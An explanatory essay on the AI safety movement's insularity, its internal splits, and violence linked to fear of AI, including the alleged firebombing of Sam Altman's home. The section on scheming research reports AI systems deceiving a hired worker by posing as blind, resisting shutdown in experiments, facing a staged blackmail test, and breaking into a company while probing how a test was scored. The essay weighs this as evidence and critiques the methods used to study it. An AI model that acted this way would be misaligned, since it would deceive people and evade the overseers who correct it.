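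Co-authorship is a more objective measure of insularity. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two. Ethics researchers kept to themselves almost as much as safety researchers did, and specialists in many fields mostly write with one another, so the separation can be explained without a fear of extinction.

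Insularity does more harm when nobody outside the circle checks the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team test of its main claim. If a quarter of all such papers had an outside check, a random sample of ten would have only about a 6% chance of including none of them. But only one person coded the papers, and nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations.

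Researchers accept some of these weaknesses so they can publish faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the models have changed. A forum post can draw expert criticism within hours, though mostly from people who share the author's assumptions.

### Scheming models and signing apes

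The most detailed warning about groupthink came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which safety advocates count among their successes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

Those attempts began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted many of the signs, and that much of the rest looked like random signing to get food or tickles. Funders withdrew after he published his results.

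Summerfield and colleagues saw similar habits in scheming research, including a reliance on striking anecdotes. In one famous example, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person to get a worker hired online to solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested hiring the worker and browsed the web for the model.

Many experiments also lacked a proper comparison. Researchers might tell a model to finish its task no matter what, then tell it to shut down, and report that it resisted. A model might waver just as much between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, and nobody would take that as a sign of bad intent. The same objection weakens the staged blackmail test of 2025, because its designers had removed the model's other ways of reaching its goal.

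They thought such errors were likely because a small, close-knit group, most of them already worried about superintelligence, had written most of the papers. They asked for better experiments because they took the danger of scheming seriously, and they did not rule it out.

A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test that nobody had designed to provoke a break-in. This was much stronger evidence that AI systems will break rules to complete a task. It gave less support to the idea that they have secret long-term plans, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. The safety community was right to expect dangerous behaviour, although many early experiments could not establish what caused it, as critics had argued.

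### Groups that changed course

Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made two major changes of direction. It began by trying to speed up AI, then spent most of two decades on the technical problem of making AI safe. In 2023 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI (2024) said that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Such an agreement seemed more feasible after ChatGPT made officials willing to discuss the danger.

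A group can be flexible about its methods and still be rigid about the danger. MIRI admitted that its main activity would probably fail, which few organisations do, and changed its strategy because it had become less hopeful about technical solutions. It kept its central belief that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

The forecasts in *AI 2027* have been more flexible. An update reported in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* moved the estimate for AI that codes autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s. Faster progress then led Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, to move his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

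*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also grades its authors' own scenario, and estimates that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the speed they had described. It acknowledges that China had not consolidated its AI projects as predicted, and that their largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

These revisions are a good sign because they went in both directions. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If a group's estimates of danger only ever rise, it is probably ignoring some of the good news. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had expected slower progress, noted that the *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards its view during 2025 and moved back early in 2026.

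Safety advocates also argue in public about allies and tactics, as they did over whether staff should leave Anthropic and over Anthropic's draft bill. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Anton Leicht's opposition to a popular movement was typical of the field's "anti-politics". A community that punished all dissent would not have these arguments so openly. But most of the arguments are about what to do, and the participants usually agree that superintelligence could be catastrophic.

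Marc Andreessen's question about what evidence would prove believers in AI danger wrong is a useful test of whether a group has become rigid. A group could answer it by saying in advance which results would lower its estimate of the danger, and by how much. *AI 2027* comes closest, though the published grades of its forecasts concern the speed of AI progress more than whether very capable AI would turn against people.

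### The split in Stop AI

Groups that become stricter about tactics may push out their most impatient members, who can then start their own groups. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI, which forbids lawbreaking, but they wanted to break the law peacefully, for example by blocking doors. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026). Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024.

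Stop AI had a similar argument the following year. Morgan (2026), who interviewed members, reports that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, though Stop AI later said it had removed him. The group had previously carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", but that autumn members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk less about extinction because very frightened people "just kind of shut down".

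Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting in November, apparently frustrated by the softer message. He later returned and asked for access to the group's money. When he did not get it, he allegedly hit Hall several times in the head. According to Hall, Kirchner said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". He later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he then disappeared.

A member of Stop AI warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers told police Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", but members of Stop AI told Morgan they knew of no specific threat. Nobody attacked the offices, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

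The group as a whole became more moderate during this dispute. Its members had already chosen a leader with a broader message, and they expelled a founder and reported him to the police even though this hurt their own reputation somewhat. The case gives little support to the idea that such groups inevitably grow more extreme, but it shows that a group can lose contact with a member when it is most worried about him.

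### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, at OpenAI's headquarters later that morning. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2026) alleges that he travelled to the city to kill the head of an AI company.

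According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, federal officials said the suspect in the attempted firebombing was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about his plan to kill Altman. The document referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to name other AI executives.

Courthouse News reported that Moreno-Gama faced two federal charges, over explosives and an unregistered firearm, and eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. According to the Associated Press (2026), his lawyer blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" and said that his client had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI, while the district attorney called the incident a "targeted attack".

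In June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet tested the allegations about what he did or why.

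PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had no role in the group and attended none of its events, though some commentators called him a PauseAI activist. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. In December 2025 he had written on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

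He had also joined Stop AI's public forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI told Goldman that the man stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. They have a reason to play down any connection, though PauseAI invited journalists and investigators to ask about its account.

### How radicals affect moderates

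The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effects" for the ways a movement's radicals help or harm its moderates. Radicals can make moderates look reasonable, so that officials prefer to deal with the moderates, but radicals can also make the public dislike the whole movement. Haines found that donations to moderate American civil rights groups rose in the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent.

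Experiments have found that extreme tactics can make a group unpopular while helping moderate groups in the same movement. In 2020, Matthew Feinberg and colleagues reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less if its members blocked roads, damaged property or used other extreme tactics. In five of the six, support for the underlying cause fell too. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Feinberg reported two experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns, with 2,772 participants in total. Radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group, which seemed less extreme by comparison.

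Insulate Britain's protests were a test of this outside the laboratory. In September 2021, the group's members began blocking motorways to demand better-insulated homes. In a YouGov poll that October, 72% of Britons opposed its actions. Yet the psychologist Colin Davis found that British newspapers mentioned insulation about twice as often after the campaign began. Rising gas prices that autumn also gave journalists a reason to write about insulation, so the protests may not explain the whole increase.

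A year later, Markus Ostarek, Cathy Rogers and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 Britons before and after Just Stop Oil, another climate group, disrupted a London motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The survey had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could have caused both changes.

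Violence in real politics has had worse results. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent protests after the murder of Martin Luther King moved between 1.5% and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the presidential election. Those protests are a better guide to public reactions to violence than a road blockade is, although they were large riots over a different issue.

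Moderates can benefit from the contrast only if people can tell the groups apart. Suppose a protest makes people who can do so three points more supportive of the moderates, and makes everyone else four points less supportive. If *q* is the share of people who can tell them apart, average support changes by

3*q* − 4(1 − *q*).

Average support rises only when *q* is above about 57%. When *q* is 40%, average support falls by 1.2 points. AI groups are probably well below the threshold, because few people have heard of them and the names PauseAI and Stop AI are easy to confuse.

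The April attack immediately caused problems for moderates. Elmore was flying to Washington to prepare a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and faced questions about the firebombing on landing. But Pew found about as much concern about AI in June as a year earlier. It did not ask what people thought of the groups, so the attack may still have hurt them.

Blockades and firebombings should be treated as different kinds of radicalism. A peaceful blockade might draw attention to a neglected demand and make PauseAI look moderate, but an attempt to kill an executive gives the industry a reason to treat ordinary critics as a security problem. Such an attempt would be wrong even if it helped those critics.

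### Who bears responsibility for violence

After the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should consider "what they have helped incite". Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic claims can radicalise young, anxious people even when nobody calls for violence. She acknowledged that Elmore had never advocated violence.

Others pointed out that AI executives, including Altman, had also warned of disaster. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, said it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want to regulate or pause AI. He warned that ignoring people's concerns could create resentment, and cited the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after employers and officials ignored their complaints about new machinery.

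Transformer compared AI with climate change, arguing that decades of climate warnings had not led to the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. The comparison is reassuring but imperfect, because thousands of companies and billions of consumers cause climate change, whereas an angry person can blame superintelligence on a handful of famous executives whose homes and offices are easy to find.

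Belief in extinction warnings is a very poor predictor of who will become violent, because almost everyone who believes them remains peaceful. But if 40 million people believed AI would probably kill everyone, and one in ten million of them responded with violence, there would be four attacks. No speaker could identify the attackers beforehand, but a movement that reaches millions should expect a few unstable or reckless listeners and plan for them.

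The wording of a warning therefore matters even when its content is true. The Center for AI Safety parted with its new public engagement director, John Sherman, a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips from his podcast surfaced. According to Transformer, he had said that the right response to the AI race was to go to the companies' laboratories and "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the work down. A listener could take his original words as approval of arson, unlike a plain statement that AI may cause human extinction.

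The recent violence and threats against people connected with AI stem from local disputes over electricity bills and noise as well as fear of the technology, so safety groups cannot be blamed for all of them. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and the councillor said he found a note reading "No data centers". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Princeton research group counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

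### What the groups do to prevent it

PauseAI bans violence and lawbreaking, vets its volunteers and moderates its public server. After the attack it banned Moreno-Gama, and a moderator began the usual deletion of his messages, but PauseAI stopped this when it realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI bans talk of violence on its forum. Since Kirchner's disappearance, members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion have been advising Stop AI on how activists can look after one another. Stop AI's organisers have also since talked more about jobs and surveillance, alongside extinction.

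A strict forum rule protects a group's reputation, but it can also push a worrying person out of sight. Moreno-Gama asked about Stop AI's rule, got a clear answer and went quiet. A moderator who receives such a question could also contact the person privately, tell a colleague and, if there is a credible threat, call the police. Stop AI did call the police about Kirchner, but its members knew him well, and moderators would find it much harder to judge a stranger from a few messages.

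PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements make violence less likely because they give frightened people something useful to do and someone to urge restraint. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it for AI groups. Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's server for two years and, by PauseAI's own account, never joined a campaign or attended an event. Access to a peaceful group online may do little to restrain someone who never gets to know its members.

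Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risks. He did not think it right to blame the safety community for the attacks on Altman's home, but he said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing radicalisation must be "an active, ongoing effort". Leaders who warn of extinction are well placed to help, because frightened followers are more likely to listen to them than to a company or the police. They can explain that killing an executive would leave the company's models, staff and rivals in place, and would make it harder to pass the laws they want.
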